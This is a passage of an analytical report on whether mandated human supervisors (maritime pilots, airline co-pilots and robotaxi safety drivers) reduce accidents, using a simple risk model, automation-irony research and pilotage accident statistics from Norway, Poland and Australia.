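# Do required human supervisors make highly automated ships, aircraft and road vehicles safer?

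## What a required supervisor is for, and how to tell whether one helps

A required supervisor is a person who must, under a law, a permit or a company rule, watch an automated vehicle and step in when needed. Some supervisors are aboard, such as the maritime pilot who joins a ship outside a harbour, the second airline pilot in a cockpit where the autopilot does much of the flying, and the safety driver behind the wheel of a robotaxi on trial. Others watch from a control room. The rules requiring them are based on an old and reasonable assumption that a trained person will notice and correct problems the machine has missed. Measurements are needed to tell whether a supervisor reduces accidents and by how much, and the answer may differ between a tanker in a narrow strait and a taxi on a city street.

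Lawmakers and regulators had to take positions on human supervision in 2026. On 1 October the Minneapolis city council voted 7 to 6 to require every driverless ride-hailing car to carry a licensed driver with immediate access to steering, braking and acceleration. Robin Wonsley, who voted for the ordinance, defended it as protection for workers, while Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against it, objected that its sponsors had refused to wait for a full research report, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day and called the requirement a backdoor ban on the technology (FOX 9, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). The council failed to override him in a 7 to 5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). In Washington, D.C., by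 contrast, a council committee voted down a bill in November that would have allowed taxis with nobody at the wheel (FOX 5 DC, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). At sea, the International Maritime Organization adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, which has been in use since 1 July and is voluntary for now. Shipping companies that follow it must decide how many ships one person ashore can watch, a problem that Ramidi, in *The MASS Code*, treats as central to the new regime.

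### Who supervises, and from where

What a supervisor can do in time depends a good deal on where they are. A person at the controls can steer and brake at once. A person aboard who only monitors can stop the vehicle, usually with a button, but does not have full driving controls; for road vehicles, this report calls that person a safety monitor. A person elsewhere relies on the vehicle's sensors and a data link. They may give remote assistance, which is advice or permission to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, or do remote driving, which is steering and braking the vehicle directly. In the last arrangement, nobody has a duty to watch the trip, though engineers and dispatchers may still look after the fleet. A role's name may not show which arrangement applies. For example, the Minneapolis ordinance used the term "human monitor" for a person with access to steering and pedals, who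 would be at the controls.

A maritime pilot is a local navigation expert who boards a ship to direct it through difficult waters, such as a river, a port approach or a channel between reefs. They usually agree a plan for the passage with the ship's officers, then direct course and speed until the ship reaches its berth or open water. They know the currents, shoals and local traffic patterns, which a crew on its first visit does not, but they know much less about the particular ship and its equipment. Compulsory pilotage is a legal requirement for certain ships to take a maritime pilot in a defined area.

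The master has overall responsibility for the ship, even while a maritime pilot is directing it, and can question or overrule the pilot's order if it seems mistaken. A ship under pilotage therefore has several people checking each other, the autopilot and the electronic chart. In open water the master hands the watch to an officer, who may be alone on the bridge at night while the ship follows a programmed track.

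An airline crew consists of a captain and a first officer. Harris explains in *Single-pilot airline operations* that international rules require at least two pilots on a large passenger aircraft. One flies, which for much of the journey means setting and watching the autopilot, while the other monitors, talks to air traffic control and reads out checklists. The monitoring pilot thus supervises a colleague as well as a machine, and can land the aircraft if that colleague falls ill.

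A safety driver sits at the controls of an automated road vehicle and must take over when the software makes a mistake. If the software is good, the driver may spend most of a shift just watching the road. According to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, the law in Washington, D.C., allows companies to test automated cars only with a safety driver behind the wheel, and the robotaxi company Waymo said in July 2026 that it had driven more than 300,000 test miles there.

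### When a supervisor lowers the accident rate

Suppose that an automated vehicle with no supervisor suffers dangerous failures, the kind that end in an accident unless somebody intervenes, at a rate p. A supervisor catches a share q of them, which leaves p(1−q). The supervisor also causes some accidents that would not have happened otherwise, at a rate h, for instance by switching off automation that was working or by giving it a wrong instruction. The accident rate with a supervisor is then

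p(1−q) + h

and the change from p is a saving of pq − h. The supervisor helps only if pq exceeds h. The figures below are invented, to show how the formula behaves; the rates are per million trips.

| p | q | h | Rate without a supervisor | Rate with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With p at 10, a supervisor who catches six failures in ten lowers the accident rate from 10 to 6, even after causing two accidents. If the automation becomes ten times better and the supervisor catches only three failures in ten, the rate rises from 1 to 2.7. Inattention accounts for only 0.3 of that rise, since a supervisor who still caught six in ten would leave the rate at 2.4. Even one who caught every failure would leave it at 2, because the supervisor causes two accidents and there is only one to prevent. A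 supervisor lowers the rate only when p is above h/q, which is about 3.3 failures per million trips when q is 0.6 and h is 2. The result therefore depends heavily on whether h shrinks as the automation improves. It might, since a person who rarely touches the controls has fewer chances to do harm, but may also do worse each time.

Airline pilots illustrate both quantities. KUNC's *Air Safety on Autopilot* (2011) described findings that pilots made manual flying errors on one in four normal flights observed by safety auditors, and that they sometimes did not know the automation had disconnected. It also reported that pilots corrected the automation's errors most of the time. The one-in-four figure is not h, because almost all of the manual errors ended harmlessly.

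When a safety driver fails to brake for a pedestrian whom the software has misjudged, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the accident belongs in p(1−q), the software failures that the supervisor doesn't catch. It is easy to put such an accident in the wrong term, but the same software in an empty car would presumably have hit the pedestrian too. The formula can also mislead because it treats p as fixed, when a company may put cruder software on the road precisely because a safety driver is there to catch its mistakes.

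### Why supervisors may catch less as automation improves

The argument that q falls goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and the automation makes both jobs harder.

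A supervisor needs skill to take over, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong when a supervisor takes over, so the task requires more skill than normal operation. The supervisor also needs to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act within seconds cannot do this and has to decide with very little information.

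Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

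Automation complacency is the decline in checking that follows long experience of automation that works. It builds over months of good service, whereas vigilance can fade within one watch, even when the operator distrusts the machine. A safety driver who makes 20 trips a day on 250 days a year makes 5,000 trips a year. At the invented rate of ten dangerous failures per million trips, that driver would meet one about every 20 years, and at one per million, about every 200. With failures so rare, there may be little to keep the driver alert, and almost nobody would learn the job by doing it. For this reason, Bainbridge remarked that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. She proposed spells of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. Her paper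 gives good reason to expect q to fall, but it reports no experiment of its own and does not estimate the size of the fall.

Even an alert supervisor needs time to take over. Takeover time runs from an alert, or from the first sign of trouble, until the person has effective control. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in each second of it. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled mean takeover times from 129 studies of vehicles with level 2 automation or higher, meaning that the car at least steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or other visual task, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. Age had no consistent effect. In conditions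 where the mean time was longer, times also varied more, so the slowest drivers were further behind the average.

Those slow drivers matter more than the average one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the pooled studies timed the takeover without judging how well people drove afterwards. Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, lists silent failures, where the automation fails without an alert, among the main influences on takeover time. It lists fatigue and trust among the influences on how well people control the car after taking over. A safety driver in the third hour of an uneventful shift is likely to do worse than a volunteer who expects something to happen.

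Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she thought the system should stop itself. Many cars can do this much of the time, but an airliner in flight never can, so a supervisor's value depends partly on whether the vehicle has somewhere safe to stop.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats both the automation and its human supervisor. Fog can blind both a camera and a lookout. A lost data link can leave a ship without shore guidance and the person ashore without information about the ship. In the invented example with ten failures and q at 0.6, suppose half of the failures also disable the supervisor. The supervisor can catch only the other five and still catches 60% of those, or three, so q drops to 0.3 with no change in skill or attention.

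A fault can add to a pilot's work while disabling some of the automation that would help with it. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues gave airline pilots a simulated Boeing 737-800 with a leak in one hydraulic system. The leak disconnected the autopilot on that side if it was engaged, but a second autopilot still worked. One airline pilot flying alone was so busy with checklists that he took almost ten minutes to engage the second autopilot. Meanwhile, the aircraft descended 12,000 feet, which air traffic control had cleared but he had not expected.

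### Failures that only a person can handle

None of this proves that q falls to zero. Engineers automate the situations they can foresee, so the remaining failures may be ones for which nobody wrote a rule. Bainbridge herself observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, though people can learn general strategies for dealing with one. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to her paper four decades later, treats the variability of human behaviour as an asset and argues that few of the usual remedies for human error would work without it. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that flights go well partly because people keep adjusting to conditions that no procedure fully describes.

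The disagreement is about which failures remain as automation improves. In another example with invented numbers, a supervisor catches nine in ten slow, odd situations but only one in ten sudden ones. If the automation produces equal numbers of each, q is 0.5. Suppose engineers then cut the total from ten to one per million trips. If nine-tenths of what remains is slow and odd, q rises to 0.82; if nine-tenths is sudden, it falls to 0.18. With h at 0.5, the same supervisor would do net good in the first case and net harm in the second. Finding out which case applies requires looking at the failures of a given vehicle in a given place, because general arguments about human nature cannot settle it.

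Removing the supervisor also does not remove human error. *Ironies of Automation*, a later engineering-journal reassessment of Bainbridge's paper of the same title, points out that people remain part of any such system after the operator has gone. People still write the software, service the sensors and decide where the vehicle may go, and p already includes their mistakes.

### What accident records leave out

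Estimating p, q and h from real accidents is hard because it requires the number of trips as well as the number of accidents. Suppose that in one year ships with a maritime pilot aboard had 30 accidents in 30,000 passages, and ships without one had 10 in 5,000. The piloted ships had more accidents but a lower accident rate, at one per thousand passages compared with two per thousand. Investigators record accidents carefully, but the number of uneventful passages is often in a port's or a company's files, if anyone has kept it.

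Even good rates mislead when the trips being compared differ. Lawmakers require maritime pilots where the water is difficult, which makes pilotage look worse than it is. Officers with a pilotage exemption certificate may sail without a pilot because they know the area well, so a comparison with them has the same bias. Robotaxi companies use safety drivers for new software and in new cities, and remove them when the cars do well. Comparing miles with and without a safety driver therefore compares early trials with mature service. The bias can run the other way if a company keeps its safety drivers on quiet roads in good weather.

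An accident that a supervisor prevents usually leaves no record. Holbrook and colleagues illustrate this with the story of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised the Allies on aircraft armour in the Second World War. Planners wanted to reinforce the places where returning planes had bullet holes, but Wald told them to reinforce the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Aviation has the reverse gap, with detailed records of flights that failed and very few of flights that somebody saved. Part of the reason is cultural, since the people the NASA team interviewed regarded coping with routine disturbances as part of their job and saw no reason to report it.

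That gap distorts the most familiar statistic in the field. Holbrook and colleagues cite analyses in which human error plays a part in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents. Kramer and colleagues give a figure of over 60 percent for flight crew error in fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. When Uber was planning air taxis, it concluded from such errors that moving to full autonomy as soon as possible was safest. But these percentages leave out the accidents that people prevented. If people prevented a hundred accidents for every one they caused, human error could still account for most of the accidents that remained.

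The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union with an interest in the answer, has tried to count the successful pilot interventions that accident statistics leave out. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) starts from 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident and audit data in which airline pilots deal with a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. That makes about 126,000 interventions per accident. Dividing by the 80 percent of accidents that involve human error gives its headline figure of more than 157,000 interventions for each such accident. Holbrook has presented the same thought experiment in slides.

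The sum gives a break-even rate. If more than one in 157,000 of those interventions averted an accident, airline crews prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to. It does not show that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they cause, because many malfunctions are minor and nobody knows how many would have ended in a crash. Still, it is hard to believe that crews fall short of the break-even rate in aircraft designed to rely on a crew. But the sum compares a crew with an empty cockpit, so it does not show how much a second pilot adds to the first.

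Accident statistics take years to settle such questions. Holbrook and colleagues note that in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, the effect of a single safety measure may take up to six years to show, and by then thousands of other things have changed. In a simulator, experimenters can avoid this wait by removing a person and repeating the same fault. Kramer and colleagues tested 36 pilots from five airlines on a hydraulic leak, running it six times each with a full crew, with one crew member resting, and with a single pilot. Full crews began the correct checklist in about a third of the time the others took. When a crew member was resting, most of the delay came from an experimental rule that kept the resting pilot out for two minutes. All 18 runs ended in a safe landing, so the test measured how much faster two people respond but could not be used to estimate q.

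Operators could better judge whether a supervisor helps by using records from ordinary service. Ramidi urges shipowners to log near misses, interventions, communications outages and false alarms during the years when the new code is voluntary, and urges regulators to make the logs comparable between companies. These logs would still mix interventions that prevented accidents with needless ones. To separate them, an analyst would have to replay each recorded situation without the person's input and see whether the vehicle would have had an accident.

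## Compulsory pilotage: accidents with and without a maritime pilot aboard

Compulsory pilotage is hard to evaluate because a strait where every large ship must take a maritime pilot has no large ships without one for comparison. Ships that sail without a pilot elsewhere are usually in easier water. Researchers therefore need places where similar ships make the same passage with and without a pilot. In *Analysis of the Impact of Exemption from Pilotage* (2019), Gucma and Łazuga could name only four with usable data: the Danish straits at the entrance to the Baltic, the Great Barrier Reef and Torres Strait off north-eastern Australia, the Bosporus at Istanbul, and Tokyo Bay.

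Much of this evidence is old. The Tokyo Bay research dates from the 1970s. The records for two of the Danish straits, the Little Belt and the Sound, cover 1982 to 1994. Those for the Bosporus and the Reef start in the 1980s and end in 2003. Only the figures for the Great Belt, from 2004 to 2012, fall wholly within the era of satellite navigation.

Gucma and Łazuga took their averages from three earlier works: Ozsoysal and Ozsoysal (2006) on casualties in the Bosporus, Lentz and Kroon (2010) on oil spills and mandatory pilotage, and White (2000) on the Great Barrier Reef, in a book on the law of the sea. The newest appeared two years before the Great Belt records end, so the averages cannot include all the data from the four waters.

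Ships in these places were not assigned maritime pilots at random either. Where taking a maritime pilot is optional, the masters who decline may be those who know the strait best, and comparing ships with and without a pilot would then understate the pilots' effect on safety. The comparison would overstate that effect if most of those who decline are careless owners saving the fee.

### The risk reduction factor

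Researchers usually express the result as a risk reduction factor, Rp, which is the estimated share of accidents that a maritime pilot's presence prevents. If ships would have 100 groundings without maritime pilots and 40 with them, Rp is 60%. Some authors use the same symbol for the share of accidents that remains, so an Rp of one third can mean a reduction of about 67%.

In the sources that Gucma and Łazuga reviewed, the reduction ranges from 50% to 80% for groundings and from 25% to 60% for collisions. It makes sense that groundings fall more, because shoals mostly stay where they are and maritime pilots specialise in knowing where that is, while a collision also depends on what the other ship does. For their own calculation, Gucma and Łazuga used 60% for groundings, 55% for collisions and 82% for impacts with fixed objects such as quays and bridges. The collision value is near the top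 of its range, and the grounding value is in the lower half of its range. They give no range for impacts, so it is hard to judge how well the sources agree on the highest of the three values.

Rp is a net figure. It is the saving pq − h as a share of p, the accident rate without a supervisor, where q is the share of failures caught and h the rate of accidents caused:

Rp = (pq − h)/p = q − h/p

An Rp of 0.6 could mean that maritime pilots catch 60% of dangerous failures and cause no accidents, or that they catch 80% and cause one new accident for every five that the ships would have had without them. A port authority could not tell which from accident totals, but would want to know because the remedy is better lookout in the first case and better ship handling in the second.

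The formula also shows why an old Rp may not hold today. Suppose q is 0.7 and maritime pilots cause one accident in every 10,000 passages. If crews alone would have ten accidents in 10,000 passages, Rp is 0.6. If satellite positioning and electronic charts cut those ten accidents to five, Rp falls to 0.5, and if they cut them to two, Rp falls to 0.2, even though the maritime pilots are as good as before. These numbers are invented, but crews now have navigation equipment that nobody had in Tokyo Bay in the 1970s.

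In all of these studies, p is for a ship with a master, officers and someone at the helm, so Rp measures what a maritime pilot adds to a crew. It cannot be applied to an autonomous ship, which would fail in different ways and might have nobody aboard to carry out or question a maritime pilot's orders.

### A forecast for the channel to Szczecin

Gucma and Łazuga, of the Maritime University of Szczecin in Poland, wanted to know what would happen if more ships could sail to the city's port without a pilot. Ships under 60 metres long were already exempt, and one proposal would have raised the limit to 90 metres. The waterway between Szczecin and the Baltic port of Świnoujście is only three to five times as wide as the ships that use it, and the port's regulations run to about 100 pages.

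They started from the average number of accidents a year between 2004 and 2014: 9.55 impacts, 4.45 collisions and 4.36 groundings. They assigned about 60% of each to ships between 60 and 90 metres, in line with the share of traffic they assumed for that group. Since those ships had maritime pilots aboard, the number of accidents without them follows from dividing by the share that maritime pilots fail to prevent:

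accidents without = accidents with / (1 − Rp)

For groundings, 2.6 a year with a maritime pilot becomes 2.6/(1 − 0.60), or 6.5 a year without one.

| Accident | Rp | A year, with a maritime pilot | A year, without | Additional accidents | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact with a fixed object | 82% | 5.7 | 31.0 | 25.3 | about 440% |
| Collision | 55% | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 | about 120% |
| Grounding | 60% | 2.6 | 6.5 | 3.9 | about 150% |

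The last column differs from the published one because Gucma and Łazuga calculate the "increase in accident rate" by dividing the new number by the old one, which gives 541%, 220% and 248%. A number that grows to 2.5 times its size has risen by 150%. They make the same mistake in their summary, where they put the combined rise in groundings and collisions at 7.1 a year, or about 230%. The rise would be about 134% within the 60 to 90 metre group, and about 80% for the whole waterway, where the 7.1 accidents would be added to the existing 8.8.

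The assumed share of traffic matters more. The paper puts ships of 60 to 75 metres at 10% of traffic and those of 75 to 90 metres at 8%, or 18% in total. It then mentions 1,580 ships, about half the traffic, without clearly identifying them. The calculation works only if that half is the 75 to 90 metre group. This is probably the intended meaning, since the paper also describes ships up to 90 metres as dominating the waterway. If 18% were right, the forecast would be 1.2 additional groundings a year instead of 3.9.

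Even with the right share, the forecast assumes its main result, because Gucma and Łazuga did not observe ships sailing to Szczecin without maritime pilots. They took Rp from studies of other waters, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. With an Rp of 50%, the lowest value in their sources, 2.6 groundings become 5.2, and with 80%, the highest, they become 13. Gucma and Łazuga believe that the true values for Szczecin are higher than the ones they used, because the channel is narrower and more complicated than the waters in the earlier studies. They may be right about a master on a first visit, but the value could well be lower for a small coaster that calls every week, because its crew already know the channel.

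### Norway's certificate holders

Norway comes closer to a direct comparison because ships there can meet the pilotage requirement either by taking a maritime pilot or by sailing under one of their own officers who holds a pilotage exemption certificate. From 2010 to 2012, ships had 18 accidents with a maritime pilot aboard and 50 under a certificate holder, according to Statistics Norway's *Ship accidents on sailings with required pilotage by type of pilotage fulfilment*. Adding the 2013 figures from a later edition of the table brings the totals to 27 and 69.

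Those counts prove nothing without the number of sailings, which Statistics Norway's *Fewer voyages with pilot on board* gives for 2012 to 2016. The accident counts for 2014 to 2016 come from the agency's *Ship accidents on sailings with required pilotage, by pilotage fulfilment*. Dividing accidents by sailings gives the following rates.

| Year | Sailings with a maritime pilot | Accidents | Per 100,000 sailings | Sailings with a certificate holder | Accidents | Per 100,000 sailings |
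|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 44,522 | 3 | 6.7 | 53,328 | 12 | 22.5 |
| 2013 | 43,773 | 9 | 20.6 | 61,339 | 19 | 31.0 |
| 2014 | 44,427 | 9 | 20.3 | 68,029 | 8 | 11.8 |
| 2015 | 41,946 | 7 | 16.7 | 72,926 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 2016 | 38,911 | 6 | 15.4 | 76,242 | 10 | 13.1 |
| All five years | 213,579 | 34 | 15.9 | 331,864 | 56 | 16.9 |

Over the five years, ships with and without a maritime pilot had almost the same accident rate. Ships with a maritime pilot had about half the rate of the others in 2012 and 2013, but a rate about 50% higher from 2014 to 2016. With so few accidents, chance alone can change the results considerably. If accidents occur independently, the 95% margin of error for the whole period runs from a 38% lower rate with a maritime pilot to a 44% higher one. The Norwegian figures are therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

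They make a reduction as large as 60% over a certificate holder look unlikely, but this does not contradict the studies of the four straits, because a certificate holder also has local knowledge. Under the current rules, described in the Norwegian Coastal Administration's *PEC requirements and conditions*, officers renewing most kinds of certificate keep each area where they have made at least one voyage in the past five years. To add an area, officers with less than a year's sailing time on the Norwegian coast need five voyages there, two of them at night. Even one voyage in five years is more experience than a foreign crew has on a first visit. If most of a maritime pilot's value lies in knowing the coast, the pilot should have a much smaller advantage over a certificate holder than over a crew new to the area.

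Ships with and without a maritime pilot also differ. The Norwegian Coastal Administration's *Cases where a PEC cannot be issued* explains that ships carrying certain substances may not use a pilotage exemption certificate and must take a maritime pilot until they have delivered the cargo and cleaned the tanks. Maritime pilots therefore handle some of the ships with the most dangerous cargoes, as well as ships whose officers have no certificate because they seldom visit. Counting accidents per sailing also gives an hour in a wide fjord the same weight as a day among islands.

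The trend for the whole coast gives certificates some support. Statistics Norway reports 36 accidents in 2009 on sailings with required pilotage. Its report *The Norwegian Coastal Administration* (2012) lists 84,732 such sailings, which gives a rate of about 42 accidents per 100,000. By 2016 the rate was about 14. Between 2012 and 2016 the share of sailings under certificate holders grew from 53% to almost 66%, and the rate for all sailings did not rise. Other improvements could have hidden a small harm from the certificates. The drop in certificate holders' accidents, from 19 in 2013 to 8 in 2014, might also reflect a change in how officials recorded accidents.

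The Szczecin waterway had about 18 accidents a year in about 5,800 ship movements, a rate about twenty times Norway's. The Polish channel is narrow, but recording practice probably explains the difference. More than half of the Szczecin accidents were impacts with fixed objects, and a port that records every bump against a quay will look far more dangerous than a coast that records only serious damage. An Rp taken from one set of records may therefore not apply to the accidents counted in another.

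### The Great Barrier Reef

Australia made pilotage compulsory in October 1991 on the inner route, which runs between the Great Barrier Reef and the coast north of Cairns, and in Hydrographers Passage, a route through the reef off Mackay. It extended the rule to Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, in October 2006. The rule covers ships at least 70 metres long and all loaded tankers. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) has licensed the maritime pilots since 1993, and private companies assign them to ships.

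Reported incidents with a maritime pilot aboard fell from six in 1993–1996 to five, then three, and finally two between 2004 and 2008, according to AMSA's *The Delivery of Coastal Pilotage Services in the Great Barrier Reef* (2008). The review panel called this a significant fall. However, the panel set out to count only incidents with a maritime pilot aboard, and its count starts two years after pilotage became compulsory on the inner route. Without a comparison group of ships that had no maritime pilot, or figures for an earlier period, the count can show at most that passages with a maritime pilot became safer, not what maritime pilots added.

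The panel's list of incidents is also mixed. It includes several near misses, a small electrical fire, and a ship that sailed through Torres Strait without a maritime pilot and came dangerously close to two ships that had pilots aboard. It names five incidents for 1993–1996, not six. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Safety issue investigation into Queensland Coastal Pilotage* (2012) has a stricter list, which covers July 1993 to February 2009 and contains nine groundings and five collisions, although one of the nine was a near-grounding. Four of the nine, all in or near the Prince of Wales Channel in Torres Strait, are missing from the panel's list.

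| Period | Incidents counted by AMSA's panel | Groundings and collisions listed by the Safety Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | 6 | 4 |
| 1997–2000 | 5 | 6 |
| 2001–2004 | 3 | 2 |
| 2005–2008 | 2 | 1 |

On the stricter list, accidents rose in the late 1990s and fell only after 2000. In February 2009, four months after the panel reported, the tanker *Atlantic Blue* grounded in Torres Strait with its maritime pilot on the bridge. Still, the number of piloted ships on the three main routes rose from about 2,300 in 1993 to over 4,700 in 2010, so accidents per passage fell by more than the accident counts did.

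Several changes could explain this, and some have little to do with maritime pilots. In 2004 Australia started a vessel traffic service for the Reef and Torres Strait. An operator ashore follows ships by radar and other position reports, and an automatic alarm sounds when a ship leaves its safe corridor. The operator gives information and advice but does not direct ships. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, groundings averaged one a year from 1997 to 2004, and there was one in the next five years. If the average had stayed at one a year, the probability of at most one grounding in five years would have been about 4%. Chance is therefore a weak explanation, but the traffic service was not necessarily the cause. A new channel also opened in 2004, which let ships avoid an especially narrow part of the inner route. Electronic navigation aids were improving. Fishing traffic on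 the inner route fell after 2003, and four of the five collisions involved fishing vessels.

Torres Strait before October 2006 would make a better test, because ships could then legally pass through it with or without a maritime pilot. For example, the bulk carrier *Aegean Falcon* grounded there in September 2002 with no maritime pilot aboard. To estimate Rp from such accidents, an analyst would need the number of passages with and without a maritime pilot, and would have to allow for differences between the two groups of ships.

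### What went wrong with a maritime pilot aboard

The individual accidents help explain why q is less than one. A passage along the inner route takes 25 to 40 hours with a single maritime pilot, and the Safety Bureau called it the longest single-pilot passage in the world. Nobody can direct a ship for that long without sleep, so the maritime pilot leaves the bridge to rest during the easier stretches, with an officer in charge.

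In three of the 14 incidents the maritime pilot was resting. The container ship *Carola* grounded in 1995 after its chief mate, tired and affected by alcohol, did not call the maritime pilot at the agreed point or make the planned turn. In three others the maritime pilot was on duty but fatigued. The refrigerated cargo ship *Peacock* ran onto Piper Reef at full speed in 1996. The maritime pilot had most likely fallen asleep in his chair, and the officer on watch did not notice the missed turn. *Doric Chariot* grounded on the same reef six years later after its maritime pilot fell asleep. He had asked to be called at a point that was too close to the reef for the ship to turn away.

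An officer who would watch closely when alone may relax when an expert is in charge, as the officer on *Peacock* may have done. If that officer would have made the turn without the maritime pilot aboard, the grounding belongs in h, even though the maritime pilot was asleep and took no action. If the officer would have missed the turn anyway, the grounding belongs in p(1−q). Investigators can establish that nobody was checking, but not what the officer would have done alone.

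Pay and supervision also affect how well a maritime pilot works. The companies paid maritime pilots a fixed sum for each passage, so they earned more by doing more passages with shorter gaps between them. In a survey of all 82 licence holders, half told the Safety Bureau that financial disadvantage conflicted with the importance they wanted to give to safety. AMSA relied on experienced colleagues, called check pilots, to assess each maritime pilot's work. By 2011 the check pilots had completed 550 assessments without failing anyone overall.

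AMSA's panel noted that earlier reviews had found no evidence that competition between the companies had harmed safety. The Safety Bureau was more critical. One of the companies, Australian Reef Pilots, objected that the Bureau had not calculated accident rates over time and so could not say whether the current system was worse than the old one. The Bureau replied that a low rate was the wrong test when a single serious spill could do unacceptable damage, and that the same mistakes kept happening. The company's objection about rates was reasonable, because the investigation found weaknesses in the arrangements but did not show how many accidents they caused. With about one accident a year, however, a serious weakness would take a long time to show up in the rates.

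Near misses would give more data if people reported them. Maritime pilots in the survey described about ten times as many grounding and collision risks as AMSA and the companies had on record. Many feared that a report would count against them or thought it would change nothing. About 11% of those who answered had taken urgent action to avoid a grounding in 2010, some of them more than once. If even a few of those actions prevented groundings, maritime pilots prevented more groundings that year than occurred in an average year, when the number was well below one. The survey does not establish who had put the ships in danger, so some maritime pilots may have been correcting their own mistakes.

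### The cost of accidents under pilotage

Insurers have records of many more accidents. Shipowners insure their liability to others through mutual associations called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Report on P&I claims involving vessels under pilotage 1999-2019* lists 1,046 incidents that cost about US$1.82 billion in total. That is about one incident a week, at an average of $1.74 million each.

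| Type of incident | Number | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a dock, crane or other object | 630 | $1.82 million |
| Collision with another vessel | 327 | $1.47 million |
| Grounding | 81 | $2.35 million |
| Damage without contact, usually from a ship's wash | 8 | $0.34 million |

Contact with docks, cranes and similar objects makes up 60% of the incidents. Gucma and Łazuga credit maritime pilots with preventing 82% of such impacts, a higher share than for any other kind of accident. These figures are compatible because maritime pilots are most often aboard when a ship is approaching or leaving its berth, where there are many objects it could hit. Hundreds of impacts can therefore happen with a pilot aboard even if pilots prevent most of them.

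The insurers counted only claims above $100,000 in which a club judged that a maritime pilot's error had caused the accident or contributed to it. The list therefore leaves out accidents in which a pilot was aboard but made no mistake. It also doesn't measure h. If a crew is heading for a shoal and the pilot overlooks it too, the pilot's error has contributed to the grounding, but the ship would also have grounded without a pilot. The International Group of P&I Clubs itself says that such accidents generally involve a collective failure on the bridge, to which the master and officers also contribute.

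The list also cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because the insurers have no matching count of passages. They say only that the incidents are very few compared with the number of times maritime pilots direct ships. They acknowledge that choosing which claims to include was often subjective and that some may be missing. The number of incidents fell after 2015, but fewer clubs sent in claims in 2017 and 2018, so the fall may not be real. Costs are even less steady, with a single claim in 2007 coming to more than $200 million, over a tenth of the total for twenty years.

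The list does show that mistakes under pilotage are common and expensive enough worldwide to justify work on preventing them. The insurers recommend better exchange of information between master and maritime pilot at the start of a passage, more training in working as a team on the bridge, and a closer look at how large container ships berth. The claims do not justify doing without maritime pilots, because they leave out the accidents that maritime pilots prevented. If the 65% average reduction that Gucma and Łazuga calculated held everywhere, maritime pilots would prevent nearly two accidents for every one that happened with them aboard.

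Attempts to price those prevented accidents favour pilotage, but they depend on the same estimates. Gucma and Łazuga calculated a net gain of more than €6 million a year for the Szczecin waterway, counting only groundings and collisions. They set the cost of accidents against the cost of the service, which they define to include the danger to maritime pilots' lives. Their accident costs come from insurance claims and exclude pollution and loss of life, which makes the estimate cautious, but any exaggeration in Rp would inflate it. They also cite a Canadian analysis that put the benefits of pilotage as high as 300 times its cost. That analysis was prepared for the Canadian Marine Pilots' Association, whose members have an interest in the result.

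### When the crew and the maritime pilot miss the same danger

A maritime pilot and a crew can catch each other's mistakes only if each has an independent way of knowing where the ship should be. Crews on the Great Barrier Reef often had no such way. Until 2011 there was no standard passage plan, and each maritime pilot brought his own. Officers who had prepared a route before he boarded often had to change it to match his, and two maritime pilots might take the same ship through differently. An officer who first sees the plan an hour before a turn cannot easily tell that the turn is late. In July 2011 AMSA published a model plan that ships can get in advance.

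Independent knowledge helps less when everyone relies on the same view. On 25 March 2000 the bulk carrier *Silver Bin* was heading south along the inner route at just under 12 knots, with the maritime pilot, the master, the third mate and a helmsman on the bridge. A prawn trawler, *Chinderah Star*, was heading north at about 9 knots. Its skipper had seen the ship and picked it up on radar but did not call it. Then a rain squall covered both vessels. The ship's crew estimated that they could see 160 metres, and rain echoes on the trawler's radar hid the ship from the skipper. Nobody on *Silver Bin* detected the trawler, by eye or radar, before the vessels collided.

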